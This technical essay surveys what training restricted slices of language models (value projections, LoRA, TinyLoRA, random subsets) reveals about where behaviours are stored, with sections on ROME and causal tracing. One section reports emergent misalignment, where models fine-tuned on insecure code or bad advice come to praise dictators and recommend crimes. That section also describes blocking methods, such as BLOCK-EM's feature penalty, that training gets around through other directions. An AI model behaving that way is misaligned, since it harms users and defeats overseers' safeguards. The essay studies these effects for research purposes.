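h = e + Σ_{k<ℓ} (A_k + M_k) + A_ℓ

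where e is the token's embedding, and A_k and M_k are the outputs of the attention and feed-forward layers of block k. Freezing the weights of block ℓ fixes none of the earlier terms. Value-only training can redirect attention in later layers by the same route, and that route also lets training damage abilities whose weights it never touches.

Aguilar froze 40% of the feed-forward units in Qwen3-1.7B, trained everything else, and traced the resulting change in the frozen units' inputs to its sources. Attention accounted for 49% of the change, the trainable feed-forward units for 27%, and the frozen units themselves for 24%. The frozen units contribute because their altered inputs change their outputs, which then reach frozen units in later blocks.

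If freezing attention had affected nothing else, it would have removed about 43% of the disturbance, measured as the squared size of the change. It actually reduced the loss of retention by 57%. The later layers probably also changed less once attention no longer disturbed their inputs.

An image classifier allows a more direct test, because its units don't share a residual stream and an experimenter can cut the connections between them. Aguilar took VGG-8, a small network trained to recognise objects, and retrained it to read digits with 70% of its units frozen. In one version, he cut every connection from a trainable unit into a frozen one. The network then recognised objects with 57.3% accuracy. With those connections left in place, its accuracy on objects was only 5.6%, about chance for 20 classes. The same units were frozen at the same weights in both versions, and both read digits with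 about 81% accuracy.

Cutting connections also removes inputs the frozen units used before, so it works only if the frozen units are well chosen. With 70% of the units frozen at random, the network kept 8.7% after the cuts.

The same fix failed in DINOv3, a vision transformer that Aguilar trained to recognise three-dimensional shapes. He froze about 40% of the feed-forward units and cut the feed-forward connections leading into them, but accuracy on images fell from 0.728 to 0.044. When he left the connections in place, it fell to 0.030. Even with those connections cut, the residual stream carried changes from the trained layers into the frozen ones.

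Zuo and colleagues put their standard document adapters only on a language model's feed-forward layers, so the key and value projections stayed frozen. A document's keys and values still changed if the adapter was active while the model read it. In most of their tests with a shortened KV cache, the model answered better when it read the document without the adapter and used the adapter only to write the answer. Changing which tokens remained in the cache did not consistently remove the difference, which suggests that the altered keys and values were themselves less useful.

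## Why different slices can reach the same behaviour

The connections that let training disturb frozen parts of a model are also one reason different slices can produce the same behaviour. A layer receives only the sum of what earlier components wrote to the residual stream, so it responds the same way whichever component supplied a change. The change may also need so little information that almost any slice can hold it, or the base model may already have the behaviour and training only has to switch it on. Several of these explanations can apply to the same experiment.

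### Training in a random subspace

In 2018, Chunyuan Li and colleagues proposed a way to measure how many directions training needs. For a network with D weights, the experimenter draws a random matrix P with D rows and d columns, keeps it fixed, and trains only the d numbers in z:

θ = θ₀ + Pz

Here θ₀ is the list of starting weights. The experimenter repeats the training with larger values of d until the network reaches a chosen share, usually 90%, of the performance of full training. That value of d is the task's intrinsic dimension. Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta applied the idea to pretrained language models in 2020 and found that fine-tuning needs far fewer directions than a model has weights.

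In three-dimensional space, a random line and a random plane nearly always meet, while two random lines nearly always miss each other. Similarly, if a model has D weights and the good solutions form an s-dimensional set, a random d-dimensional subspace will typically meet that set only if d + s is at least D. A low intrinsic dimension therefore suggests that the good solutions extend in almost every direction, so training can still find one under many unrelated restrictions on the weights.

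Freezing everything outside a slice is a restriction of this kind. Training only the value weights of Llama-3.1-8B can move them in 134 million directions, far more than most fine-tuning tasks seem to need. But unlike a random subspace, a slice may contain only useless directions. For example, training the roughly 49,000 key biases of OPT-1.3B cannot change the output.

### How much information training supplies

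Thinking Machines Lab fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B with reinforcement learning on MATH and GSM8K. With the learning rate tuned for each setup, rank-1 LoRA on all matrices reached the same peak accuracy as full fine-tuning, within the noise. The lab had expected this, because each solution is only marked right or wrong, which gives at most one bit of information. In the MATH run, the model wrote 32 solutions to each of about 10,000 problems, so the marks contained at most about 320,000 bits, while the rank-1 adapter had about 3 million parameters.

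The true amount of information is lower, because a predictable mark carries less than one bit. If a model solves nine out of ten problems, each mark carries 0.47 bits on average.

Supervised training supplies information with every token of the example text, so it can fill an adapter's capacity much sooner. In the lab's supervised runs, low-rank adapters matched full fine-tuning at first and then fell behind, sooner at lower ranks.

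The same count for rank-1 adapters on the value projections of Llama-3.1-8B alone gives

32 × (4,096 + 1,024) = 163,840 parameters

At 16 bits each, the value adapters' weights take up 2.6 million bits, about eight times the estimate for the whole MATH run. But trained weights do not hold useful information that densely. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2024) measured about 2 bits per parameter for facts in models trained from scratch. If the same density applied to adapters, the value adapters could hold 327,680 bits, just above the estimate.

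The value adapters are therefore probably large enough to hold what the model can learn from the marks. Training them could still fail, because a rank-1 update to the values may not be able to make the necessary change. On MATH, the lab's attention-only adapters did worse than its feed-forward adapters, even though both should have had enough capacity. The calculation also gives no reason to think that the skill is stored in the value projections, since rank-1 adapters on the key projections have the same number of parameters.

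### Learning with 13 parameters

Morris, Mireshghallah and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason in 13 Parameters*, went far below the size of a rank-1 adapter. Their method, TinyLoRA, changes each weight matrix to

W' = W + UΣ (Σ_i v_i P_i) Vᵀ

U, Σ and V come from a singular value decomposition, which splits W into separate directions ordered by strength. Morris and colleagues kept the two strongest. The P_i are fixed random 2 by 2 matrices, and training changes only the numbers v_i. Several weight matrices can share the same v_i, so 13 numbers are enough to adjust every attention and feed-forward matrix in the model.

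The table shows percentage accuracies for Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct after reinforcement learning on hard mathematics problems. The average covers six mathematics benchmarks, including GSM8K.

| Trained parameters | GSM8K | Average |
|---|---|---|
| None | 88.2 | 40.3 |
| 13 | 91.8 | 50.1 |
| 196 | 92.2 | 53.2 |
| 100,352 | 92.8 | 54.6 |
| All 7.6 billion | 91.7 | 55.2 |

Training 13 parameters gave two thirds of the average gain from full training, and training 196 gave 87%. In separate runs on GSM8K alone, Morris and colleagues report that training 13 parameters raised the score from 76% to 91%. The untrained model scored 12 points lower in those runs than in the table, which takes its figures for the untrained and fully trained models from an earlier study. Part of the 15-point gain may therefore come from how the test prompts the model or extracts its answers.

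Supervised training on GSM8K did much worse than reinforcement learning at these sizes. It reached 83% with 13 parameters and 84% with 120, while reinforcement learning reached 91% and 95%. Morris and colleagues suggest that a worked solution contains many details that don't affect whether it is correct, and that a supervised model has to fit them all.

But training with a signal on every token does not always require a large adapter. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) trained copies of Qwen3.5-4B by reinforcement learning with rank-64 LoRA, then used TinyLoRA to train new copies of the base model to imitate them. Each new copy wrote its own answers, and the copy it was imitating provided a training signal for each token. Even after the researchers rounded every trained number to one of five levels, the new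 copies kept 84% to 97% of the original copies' accuracy in mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries. Ordinary supervised training may need a larger adapter because the model has to imitate text unlike its own.

Zhu and colleagues also derived a limit on how much worse the small model could do on new problems than on its training problems. The part of the limit that depends on the update's compressed size came to 7 or 8 percentage points in three of the four areas, which by their formula implies an update of roughly 5,000 to 7,000 bits. The limit covers only the final update, but the first copy needed a much larger adapter to discover the behaviour.

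TinyLoRA shows that a useful change to a model can be specified with very few numbers, but those numbers alter matrices in every layer.

### Training random subsets

In *The Multiple Ticket Hypothesis*, Adewuyi, Okibe and Ivanov (2026) randomly picked 1% of the entries in every weight matrix and froze the rest, then used reinforcement learning to fine-tune Qwen2.5 models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion weights. They repeated this with 20 different random subsets. On mathematics problems and a task that involved sorting names, nearly all the subsets did at least as well as full fine-tuning.

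The subsets had very little in common. If each contains a share p of the weights, the number they share divided by the number in either is on average

p² / (2p − p²) = p / (2 − p)

For p = 0.01 this is 0.005, which matches what Adewuyi and colleagues measured. Training therefore doesn't have to change one particular set of weights to teach the models these tasks.

Performance held up when training was limited to roughly 0.05% of the weights, but dropped sharply at 0.01%, or about 49,000 weights in the smaller model. The researchers argue that random subsets work because reinforcement learning takes small steps, which matter only in a few directions. In one task they estimated that the gradients had an effective rank of 44. This estimate is consistent with their explanation but does not predict where performance drops, since 49,000 is about a thousand times 44.

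They also conclude that the number of trainable weights matters more than which weights they are, but in their own comparison, random subsets spread over the whole model did better than training confined to the first or last layer with the same share of weights frozen. Value-only training has the advantage of reaching every layer.

When all weights are free to change, training is more likely to change some than others. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tunes a Sparse Subnetwork in Large Language Models* (2025) reports that two runs with different random seeds shared about 60% of their changed weights, compared with about 20% expected by chance. Together with the results from random subsets, this suggests that the weights training tends to change often don't need to change for the model to learn the behaviour.

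The same finding had already appeared in supervised training. *Random Masking Finds Winning Tickets for Parameter Efficient Fine-tuning* (2024) reported that training random subsets of the weights gave accuracy comparable to full fine-tuning on language tasks. More trainable weights can even be a disadvantage. *Structure Over Scale* describes reinforcement learning runs with moderate batch sizes that failed abruptly once the LoRA rank passed a threshold. A small slice may therefore match a larger one because the larger one was harder to train.

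### What the base model can already do

Models differ widely in how many parameters must be trained to reach the same performance. Morris and colleagues found that Qwen models needed about a tenth as many as Llama models, and that Llama barely improved with fewer than five trained parameters.

This is probably because the Qwen models had already learned more of the mathematics. Their pretraining data included mathematical material, and they may also have seen problems like those in the tests. The amount of information in the marks cannot easily explain the difference, because the models trained on similar problems. Morris and colleagues suggest that the knowledge may be present before training and that only the style has to change, for example towards longer solutions.

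In *How Low Can You Go*, Kulkarni, Sartor and colleagues (2026) kept TinyLoRA but replaced gradients with a guided search. Their program tries a setting of the few parameters, counts how many problems the model solves, and uses the results so far to choose the next setting. Across the models with 7 to 8 billion weights, the search needed about 2,000 attempted solutions on average to overtake the final accuracy of reinforcement learning, which used 101,000. Each attempt is marked only right or wrong, so 2,000 attempts provide at most 2,000 bits of information. That little information was enough to match what reinforcement learning had achieved with these few parameters. We would expect this if training mainly brings out an existing ability.

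Reinforcement learning also selects for existing abilities. A common version, GRPO, compares the solutions that a model writes to the same problem. It gives solution j the weight

A_j = (R_j − mean(R)) / std(R)

where R_j is 1 for a correct solution and 0 for a wrong one. If every solution is wrong, the numerator is zero for all of them and the problem teaches the model nothing. Training can begin only with problems that the base model solves at least occasionally. The success of very small slices in reinforcement learning may therefore say more about what the base model could already do than about how much a small slice can learn.

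### Switching on a bad character

Emergent misalignment is broad misbehaviour that appears after fine-tuning on a narrow set of harmful examples. Betley and colleagues discovered it in 2025 by training models on 6,000 examples of insecure code. The models then sometimes praised dictators or recommended crimes when asked questions unrelated to code. When the researchers presented the same code as material for a security course, most of the effect disappeared. The examples contain no praise of dictators, so the model must have generalised from something it already had.

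Nadaf (2026), in *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, looked for such a subspace in Qwen2.5-14B-Instruct before any harmful training. He ran the same answers through the model twice, once with an instruction describing the speaker as dangerously reckless and once with an instruction describing the speaker as careful. Because the answers were identical, the difference in the residual stream reflects how the model represents the speaker. He extracted a few directions from these differences in each of four subject areas. The directions overlapped far more between subjects than random ones would (0.51 compared with 0.0008 on a scale from 0 to 1).

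If the columns of U are perpendicular unit vectors that span these directions, the following step removes them from a residual-stream vector h:

h ← h − UUᵀh

Nadaf removed the extracted directions at three layers throughout fine-tuning on bad advice. This cut the share of misaligned answers to unrelated questions from 27.7% to zero, while removing the same number of random directions left it at 27.5%. Nadaf also added the extracted directions to the original model, without any fine-tuning, and the share rose with the strength of the addition, reaching 45.4%. The original model could therefore already produce the behaviour if its activations were shifted in the right directions.

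The same projection had no effect when Nadaf applied it to the weight gradients. Misalignment was 26.6% with the projection and 26.7% without it. One possible reason follows from the way a layer combines its weights and its input. Suppose that the projection works perfectly, so that the update ΔW to a matrix satisfies UᵀΔW = 0. If earlier layers change the input by Δx, the output along U becomes

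Uᵀ(W + ΔW)(x + Δx) = UᵀWx + UᵀWΔx

The update adds nothing along U directly, but the original matrix W still turns the changed input into movement along U, so training can reach those directions through weights it never changes. An optimiser such as Adam, which rescales each weight's step separately, could also restore part of what the projection removes from the gradient.

The runs with projected activations trained seven kinds of matrix, while those with projected gradients trained only the two kinds that write to the residual stream. This difference makes the comparison between the two experiments less exact, but each result is sound on its own because each experiment had its own control.

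Projecting the activations also eliminated the narrow bad advice that the training was meant to teach, with the model's score for giving it falling from 0.902 to zero. The projection may have removed the model's ability to play any bad adviser, not just its tendency to generalise to other subjects. When Nadaf removed the directions only after training, misalignment fell by about a third, so the trained model may also express misalignment in other ways. The results come from a single model, but they are strong evidence that its training used an existing representation of character.

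### Replacing a blocked route

Ustaomeroglu and Qu (2026), in *BLOCK-EM*, tried to prevent emergent misalignment by blocking particular features inside Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They used a sparse autoencoder, a separate network that describes a residual-stream vector as a combination of many features, few of them active at once. At layer 20, they found 20 features that could cause misalignment in the base model and reduce it in a misaligned one. They then fine-tuned the model on incorrect financial advice with a penalty for moving these features in the harmful direction. For a feature that rises with misalignment, the penalty is

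λ · max(0, z − z_base)²

where z is the feature's activation in the model under training, z_base is its activation in the base model, and λ sets the strength.

After one pass through the data with ordinary fine-tuning, about 40% of the model's answers to a separate set of questions were misaligned. A strong penalty lowered this to 2.8% but made 12% of the answers incoherent. The penalty could not affect the weights in layers after the twentieth, which were still free to change. When Ustaomeroglu and Qu froze layers 21 to 32, the penalty lowered misalignment from 38% to 3% with hardly any loss of coherence, and the model still learned to give the bad financial advice.

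With more passes through the data, misalignment gradually returned despite the penalty. It also returned with layers 21 to 32 frozen, so its return did not depend on changes to those layers. Two further tests suggest that the responsible changes were at layer 20 or earlier. Replacing the misaligned model's layer-20 activations with the base model's during generation eliminated the misalignment. A new search at layer 20 also found other features that could produce misalignment, and adding these to the penalty kept it lower during long training. Fine-tuning had apparently used different directions in the same layer that had a similar effect.

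BLOCK-EM shows that training can still produce a behaviour when the route it takes first is blocked. The method restricts activations rather than weights, so this is not a direct comparison of slices.

Facts are a more surprising case. Allen-Zhu and Li trained language models from scratch on invented biographies and estimated the minimum number of bits needed to account for the facts each model could recall. After seeing each fact 1,000 times, models of several designs stored about 2 bits per parameter. Models without any feed-forward layers came close to this figure. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites a later estimate of about 3.6 bits per parameter for GPT-style models.

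Attention layers can therefore store facts about as densely as a complete transformer, if the model is trained from scratch without feed-forward layers and the facts are repeated often enough. Removing the feed-forward layers still lowers the total number of facts the model can store, because it removes most of the parameters. The result does not show where an ordinary model keeps its facts, since a model with both kinds of layer may use them differently.

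How much a model stores depends on how often it sees each fact. After 100 exposures per fact, a GPT-2 model with feed-forward layers stored only about 1 bit per parameter. Llama and Mistral designs stored less, and Allen-Zhu and Li traced the gap to the gated feed-forward layers in those designs. Fine-tuning often provides few repetitions. For example, Aguilar's 40 passes over four phrasings amount to 160 exposures per fact. With so few, two designs with the same eventual capacity may still learn at different speeds.

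### New facts, new skills and changes of style

Storing a random fact takes a minimum number of bits. In Allen-Zhu and Li's biographies, an employer takes about 8 bits because it comes from a list of 263, and a birth date takes about 16. Thirteen 16-bit parameters hold 208 bits, so they can store at most about a dozen birth dates, however they are trained. If information is the main limit, slices of different sizes should perform equally well on a short list of facts, and the smallest should fail first as the list grows.

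A method that only switches on existing abilities should fail to teach a model invented facts, because the model has never seen them. The general-knowledge results of Zhu and colleagues do not contradict this, because their test accepted answers only in a certain format, so a model could gain points by learning to present what it already knew. If attention and feed-forward layers can instead replace each other, either should be able to learn new facts while the other stays frozen. Attention-only adapters did so in Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B, but in LLaMA-7B they learned fewer than half of the facts. Training may have failed to find a way for them to learn the rest, even if one exists.

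For skills, the information explanation predicts that the training signal matters as much as the task. Training on marks for right and wrong answers should need a much smaller slice than training on long demonstrations, as Morris and colleagues found on GSM8K. If most of the skill is already present, the size of slice needed should also depend on the base model, which fits the difference between Qwen and Llama. A skill the model has never shown should need more extensive changes, and reinforcement learning may never get started on it. Replacement routes should help as long as the frozen parts can still do the necessary reading and computing.

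Under all three explanations, slices should differ least when training changes only style. A preference for short answers or a certain tone takes little information to specify, the base model can usually already write that way, and many components can shift the residual stream in the required direction. In some cases, adding a constant steering vector would be enough. Emergent misalignment resembles a change of style in this respect, though its consequences are more serious.

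The explanations differ on what should happen when someone blocks the behaviour inside the network. If every route depends on the same existing directions, removing them should stop the behaviour whichever slice is trained, but if other directions can take over, the behaviour should return with more training. Nadaf reports that when he removed the whole subspace, misalignment did not return during a second pass through the data. In BLOCK-EM, it returned despite a penalty on 20 features. The studies used different models and kinds of restriction, so the results may differ because of how completely each study blocked the relevant directions.

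## Does an equal outcome show where a behaviour is stored?

If training only the value projections gives the same score as training only the feed-forward layers, the scores alone don't show where the behaviour is stored, or whether it has a particular location. This is partly because "stored in" can mean several things. Some people would conclude that the behaviour is in the value projections, because training them was enough, while others would conclude that it is in no particular place, because training either slice was enough.

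### Six meanings of "stored in"

Suppose fine-tuning has given a base model a new behaviour, and let S be some part of the network. Someone who says the behaviour is stored in S may mean any of the following.

| Meaning | Claim | Test |
|---|---|---|
| Changed weights | Fine-tuning changed the weights in S | Compare the weights before and after |
| Trainable sufficiency | Training S alone can produce the behaviour | Freeze everything else and train |
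| Transplant sufficiency | The trained weights of S produce the behaviour in the base model | Copy them into the base model |
| Necessity | The fine-tuned model needs the change to S | Restore S to its base weights |
| Mediation | The effect of fine-tuning passes through S when the model runs | Swap the activations of S between the two models |
| Prior ability | S already did part of the work in the base model | Disable S in the base model |

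A slice experiment tests only trainable sufficiency. The other properties need different experiments, such as transplanting weights or swapping activations, and the results can conflict. In the regression model discussed earlier, training the value matrix alone removed most of the avoidable error, so it comes close to trainable sufficiency. But it fails the transplant test, because copying the fully trained version into the pretrained model made the predictions far worse.

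Fine-tuning can also change weights other than those that store the model's prior ability. In the recall model that Vasudeva and colleagues analysed, the facts stayed in a matrix that fine-tuning did not need to change.

### A model with two weights

A model small enough to solve by hand shows how the location of a change depends on the training. It has two layers, which multiply the input x first by 1 + a and then by 1 + b:

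output = (1 + a)(1 + b)x

Both weights start at 1, so an input of 1 gives an output of 4. The task is to raise that output to 6.

| What training changes | a | b | First layer's output | Final output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 1 | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| a only | 2 | 1 | 3 | 6 |
| b only | 1 | 2 | 2 | 6 |
| Both | 1.449 | 1.449 | 2.449 | 6 |

All three trained models return 6x for every x, so no test of their outputs can distinguish them. Yet training changed a in one model, b in another, and both in the third, because those were the weights the experimenter allowed to change.

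In the jointly trained model, both factors equal √6 because they start equal and share a learning rate, so gradient descent changes them by the same amount. Transplanting only the new a into the base model gives 2.449 × 2 ≈ 4.90, and transplanting only the new b gives the same. Each transplant gives an increase of 0.90, for a total of 1.80 out of the required 2. The remaining 0.20 is the product of the two changes (0.449²), which appears only when both are present.

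Restoring the weights gives different shares. Resetting a or b alone in the jointly trained model lowers the output from 6 to 4.90, a loss of 1.10. The two losses add up to 2.20, more than the whole gain. Transplanting a recovers 45% of the behaviour but resetting it removes 55%, so the transplant result does not show that a holds 45% of the behaviour.

The learning rate affects the location too. If the steps are small, gradient descent keeps the quantity

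(1 + a)²/η_a − (1 + b)²/η_b

constant, where η_a and η_b are the learning rates of the two weights. With a rate for a four times that for b, joint training ends at a ≈ 1.72 and b ≈ 1.20. Transplanting the new a now gives 5.45 and transplanting the new b gives 4.41. The behaviour looks as if it were mostly in a, though the only thing that distinguishes a from b in this task is the experimenter's choice of rate.

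Mediation gives another answer. In the model where only a was trained, the second layer keeps its old weight, but the whole effect passes through it. Replacing that layer's output with the base model's output of 4 removes the entire gain.

### From one successful slice to a location

The argument from success (argument A) has three premises:

1. After training that could change only S, the model shows the behaviour.
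2. The base model lacked the behaviour and differs from the trained model only in S.
3. If two models differ in a behaviour, the behaviour is stored where their weights differ.

It concludes that the behaviour is stored in S.

The first premise can be tested by measurement. Half of the second is true by construction, because the mask kept all other weights fixed. The other half is often doubtful, because a base model can have an ability that it rarely shows. In many of the mathematics experiments, the base model already solved most of the problems.

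The argument fails at its third premise. The weights that differ contain the difference between the models, but the behaviour may also depend on everything the models share. In the two-weight model, training a alone works only because 1 + b is not zero. If b had started at −1, the output would be zero whatever the value of a. Likewise, the 13 parameters that Morris and colleagues trained to improve a model's mathematics cannot contain the mathematics, and they made a difference only in combination with 7.6 billion frozen weights.

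People also often extend the conclusion to models trained in other ways. Even if the change is in S when only S is trained, full fine-tuning may make the change elsewhere, as the last row of the table shows.

The argument is much stronger when limited to information the base model cannot have had. Suppose an experimenter invents a person's phone number after pretraining and trains only S until the model can output it. The frozen weights were fixed before the number existed, so the information about it must have entered through S. The model still needs its frozen weights to process the question and produce the digits, but it makes sense to say that the number itself is in S.

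Researchers use this reasoning to build models in which they know where certain information is stored. *Gradient Routing* (2024) makes the mask depend on the training example, so different data change different parts of the network. In *LACUNA* (2026), Boglioni, Rousset and colleagues applied such masks to models with 1 and 7 billion weights. They divided the personal details of invented people into six groups and let each group change only its own randomly chosen 5% of the maskable weights. Ordinary text could change all the weights, which helped the models keep their general abilities.

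### From a tie to no location

The argument from equal outcomes (argument B) runs as follows:

1. S₁ and S₂ have no weights in common, and training either one alone gives equally good results.
2. If the behaviour had a particular place, training a slice outside that place would give worse results.

It concludes that the behaviour is in no particular place.

The first premise requires evidence that the outcomes are equal, and failing to detect a difference is not enough. Two slices that tie on the target score may also differ on other measures. The second premise is false in the two-weight model. Training a alone and training b alone give identical outputs, which shows that either weight can hold the change, but in each trained model only one of them does.

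Lee, Hwang and colleagues (2025), in *Does Localization Inform Unlearning?*, tested the second premise on real language models. They studied unlearning, which is training that aims to make a model forget certain material while keeping the rest. The experiment had three steps:

1. They trained all the weights of a model on questions and answers about invented authors, leaving out a tenth of the material.
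2. They taught the model the missing tenth while changing only a random 10% of its feed-forward value vectors. (These are the vectors that a feed-forward layer adds to the residual stream, and they have nothing to do with the value projections in attention.)
3. They made the model forget that tenth again, changing either the same 10% of the vectors or a different random 10%.

They ran this test with two models, four unlearning methods and two measures of the balance between forgetting and retention. None of the 16 comparisons showed a significant difference between the right place and the wrong one (all p-values were above 0.3). On the measure that runs from 0 to 1, the average gap was between 0.004 and 0.018. They set no margin for equality in advance, but gaps this small make a large advantage unlikely.

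The new facts were therefore stored in a known place, yet training a different place suppressed them about as well. In a further test, Lee, Hwang and colleagues trained the vectors to reproduce the feed-forward outputs of the model that had never seen the missing tenth. Training the wrong 10% of the vectors came about as close to those outputs as training the right 10%. The researchers caution that facts confined to a slice by freezing the other weights may behave differently from facts that a model learns with all its weights.

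Argument B is much more convincing as an objection to argument A. If someone says a behaviour is stored in S₁ because training S₁ works, getting an equally good result by training S₂ removes that reason. The objection is especially strong when S₂ is a random slice of the same size, since nobody has reason to think a random slice is special. But it doesn't show where the behaviour is stored in any given model.

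### The same dispute about facts

Researchers who study how language models recall facts have already had much of this debate, mostly through experiments that edit a model's weights or activations at chosen places.

In *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Are Key-Value Memories* (2020), Geva, Schuster and colleagues tested the idea that feed-forward layers act as memories. They call each row of a layer's first matrix a key and the matching row of the second matrix a value. Each value makes certain next tokens more likely. They sampled 160 keys from a 16-layer model and found the 25 pieces of training text that activated each key most. Graduate students read these texts and found at least one common pattern for every key. Patterns in the lower layers were mostly about wording, such as a shared last word, while those in the upper layers were more often about meaning, such as a shared topic of television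 programmes.

The values partly matched the keys. In the upper layers, a value's top-ranked token was the next token in the text that activated its key most strongly up to 3.5% of the time, compared with 0.0004% by chance. In the lower ten layers, the rate was close to zero. Geva and colleagues also found that a typical input activates hundreds of these memories in each layer. In at least 68% of cases, the layer's top-ranked token differed from that of every individual memory. The layers may well work as memories, but not with one fact per row. The evidence also covers only associations between texts, keys and values, so it does not show how changing a row would affect a fact.

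Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used interventions instead. Their method, causal tracing, runs a model three times on a sentence such as "The Space Needle is in downtown", which should continue with "Seattle":

1. The clean run records all the activations.
2. The corrupted run adds random noise to the embeddings of the subject, "The Space Needle", so that the model usually loses the answer.
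3. The restored run repeats the corrupted run but puts one clean activation back.

The rise in the probability of "Seattle" between the second and third runs measures how much that activation matters. In GPT-2 XL, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by an average of 18.6 percentage points across 1,000 facts. Restoring the residual stream at the subject's last token recovered up to 8.7 points, at layer 15. Restoring feed-forward outputs at that token recovered up to 6.6 points, and restoring attention outputs there recovered up to 1.6. Attention mattered more at the last token of the sentence, where the model produces its answer.

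This is evidence of mediation, so Meng and colleagues also tried to change facts by editing the weights. Their method, ROME, treats the second feed-forward matrix W of one layer as a table of keys and values. To make it return a new value v for the subject's key k, they set

W' = W + (v − Wk)(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k)

where C describes how the layer's keys vary in ordinary text. Multiplying W' by k gives exactly v, and C keeps the disturbance to other keys small.

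"Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT" compared ROME with ordinary fine-tuning of a single layer, on false facts such as "the Eiffel Tower is in Rome". Both methods made GPT-2 XL prefer the new answer in 100% of cases. On rephrased prompts, ROME succeeded in 96.4% of cases and fine-tuning in 87.9%. For related subjects whose facts should not change, the model preferred the right answer in 78.1% of cases before editing, 75.4% after ROME and 40.4% after fine-tuning.

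The ROME paper also tested an edit to the attention weights, training the query, key and value projections of layer 33 with a tight limit on how far each weight could move. The edited model repeated the trained statement that the Eiffel Tower is in Rome, but still called the tower a symbol of France when asked what it was. The model edited with ROME called it the symbol of Rome. The attention edit therefore taught the model a sentence, while ROME taught it something closer to a fact. Training attention layers does not always have this limitation, since Falcon-7B and Mistral-7B answered most rephrased questions correctly when trained with attention adapters.

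It is debatable whether even ROME changes a fact. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) tested whether edits carry over to the reversed statement and to synonyms. ROME did much worse on these than on the edited statement itself, and the paper concludes that the edits look more like patterns of token expression than like factual knowledge. Meng and colleagues had already noted that each edit works in only one direction, so changing both takes two edits.

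### Does tracing tell an editor where to edit?

In *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023), Hase, Bansal and colleagues asked whether the two kinds of evidence agree for individual facts. They took 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion weights, could complete correctly. For each fact, they measured the causal tracing effect and the success of a ROME edit at each of several layers. They defined success as the increase in the new answer's probability divided by the largest possible increase.

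Edits did not generally work better at layers with a larger tracing effect, although they should if the best place to edit a fact is where it is stored. At layer 6, the usual choice for ROME in this model, the correlation between tracing effect and edit success was slightly negative (−0.13), and at most other layers it was near zero. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%.

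A weakness of these figures is that ROME's average success was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every tested layer except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. Much of the 94.7% probably comes from the difference between the last layer and the rest. But Hase and colleagues also tried three other editing methods and four other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average, which left more to explain, but tracing still added at most 3.2 percentage points. The result also held for rephrased prompts, another dataset and GPT-2 XL.

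Hase and colleagues suggest that "many layers could store a fact, and it happens that some do." Information builds up in the residual stream from layer to layer, so an edit at one layer can override what another layer adds. Meng and colleagues had conjectured that any middle feed-forward layer could store any fact. On this view, causal tracing measures where a model carries a fact now, while editing measures where a different fact could be put, so both results can be right without confirming each other. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME works best on average.

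Qian, Hong and colleagues (2026), in *Storage Is Not Strategy*, put invented facts into known parts of Qwen2.5-7B, so they did not have to rely on causal tracing, which may be a poor way to find where facts are stored. Their own method for locating the facts scored 0.98, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. They then unlearned each of 36 facts, once by training a LoRA adapter and once by training the model's original weights. The adapter gave the better result for 35 facts, but the better choice matched the place of storage for only 17, so knowing where a fact was stored did not show where best to intervene.

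In *Mechanistic Unlearning*, Guo, Syed and colleagues (2025) defend a different kind of localisation, which looks for the feed-forward layers that look up a fact rather than the components that strongly affect the final answer, which causal tracing finds. For facts about athletes, they found the lookup layers by checking where a simple classifier suddenly became able to read an athlete's sport from the activations. They argue that unlearning guided by effects on the output may fail when someone extracts the fact in another way. If so, Hase and colleagues may have found no connection partly because of what they counted as a successful edit.

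### Random places as a control

In *Does Editing Provide Evidence for Localization?*, Wang and Veitch (2025) asked the same question about truthfulness. An earlier method, inference-time intervention, uses classifiers to find the attention heads whose activations best separate true from false answers, then adds a fixed vector to those heads' outputs. Wang and Veitch first confirmed that in Alpaca-7B, which has 1,024 heads, the method works far better with the 16 selected heads than with 16 random ones (p = 1.6 × 10⁻⁸), which looks like strong evidence that truthfulness is in the selected heads.

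But the vectors came from the same activations used to select the heads, so a random head might do badly only because this method gives it a poor vector. The researchers therefore used pairs of true and false answers to train the best edit they could find for each set of heads. With trained edits, the 16 selected heads and 16 random heads each made the model about as truthful and informative as training all the heads did.

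Wang and Veitch then edited single heads. Of 24 heads chosen at random, 5 matched the result of training all heads, and none of the 5 had scored well with the classifiers. They conclude that a successful edit shows only that editing that place can change the behaviour. They argue that calling a place the location of a behaviour requires showing at least that editing it works better than editing a random alternative.

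The single-head result is less clean than it first appears. The edit adds this vector to the residual stream:

(p · o) W_h q

Here o contains the outputs of all 32 heads in the layer, W_h is the output projection of the chosen head, and training adjusts the vectors p and q. The edit can write only through the chosen head, but p lets it read from every head in the layer. The choice of head also mattered when only one was used, because 19 of the 24 heads did not match full training. With 16 heads, the choice seemed hardly to matter.

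The selected heads kept a small advantage on multiple-choice questions, which test the probability the model assigns to given answers rather than what it writes. These heads may have some special connection to what the model represents as true, even though other heads work just as well for changing what it writes.

### When training a slice is informative

A slice that fails can reveal more than one that succeeds. Suppose that the two-weight model starts with b = −1. No value of a can then produce an output of 6, while training b alone succeeds. We learn that b has to change. (We do not learn that the whole behaviour is in b, because the first layer still supplies a factor of 2.)

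In a real model, training may fail for reasons unrelated to what the slice can do. A failure is therefore evidence of the slice's limits only if the training conditions were as fair as a claim of equal outcomes requires, and if another slice of similar size succeeds on the same data. The failure of the attention adapters in LLaMA-7B does not meet this standard, because poor training could explain it. The key biases in OPT models are a much clearer case, because they cannot affect the output at all.

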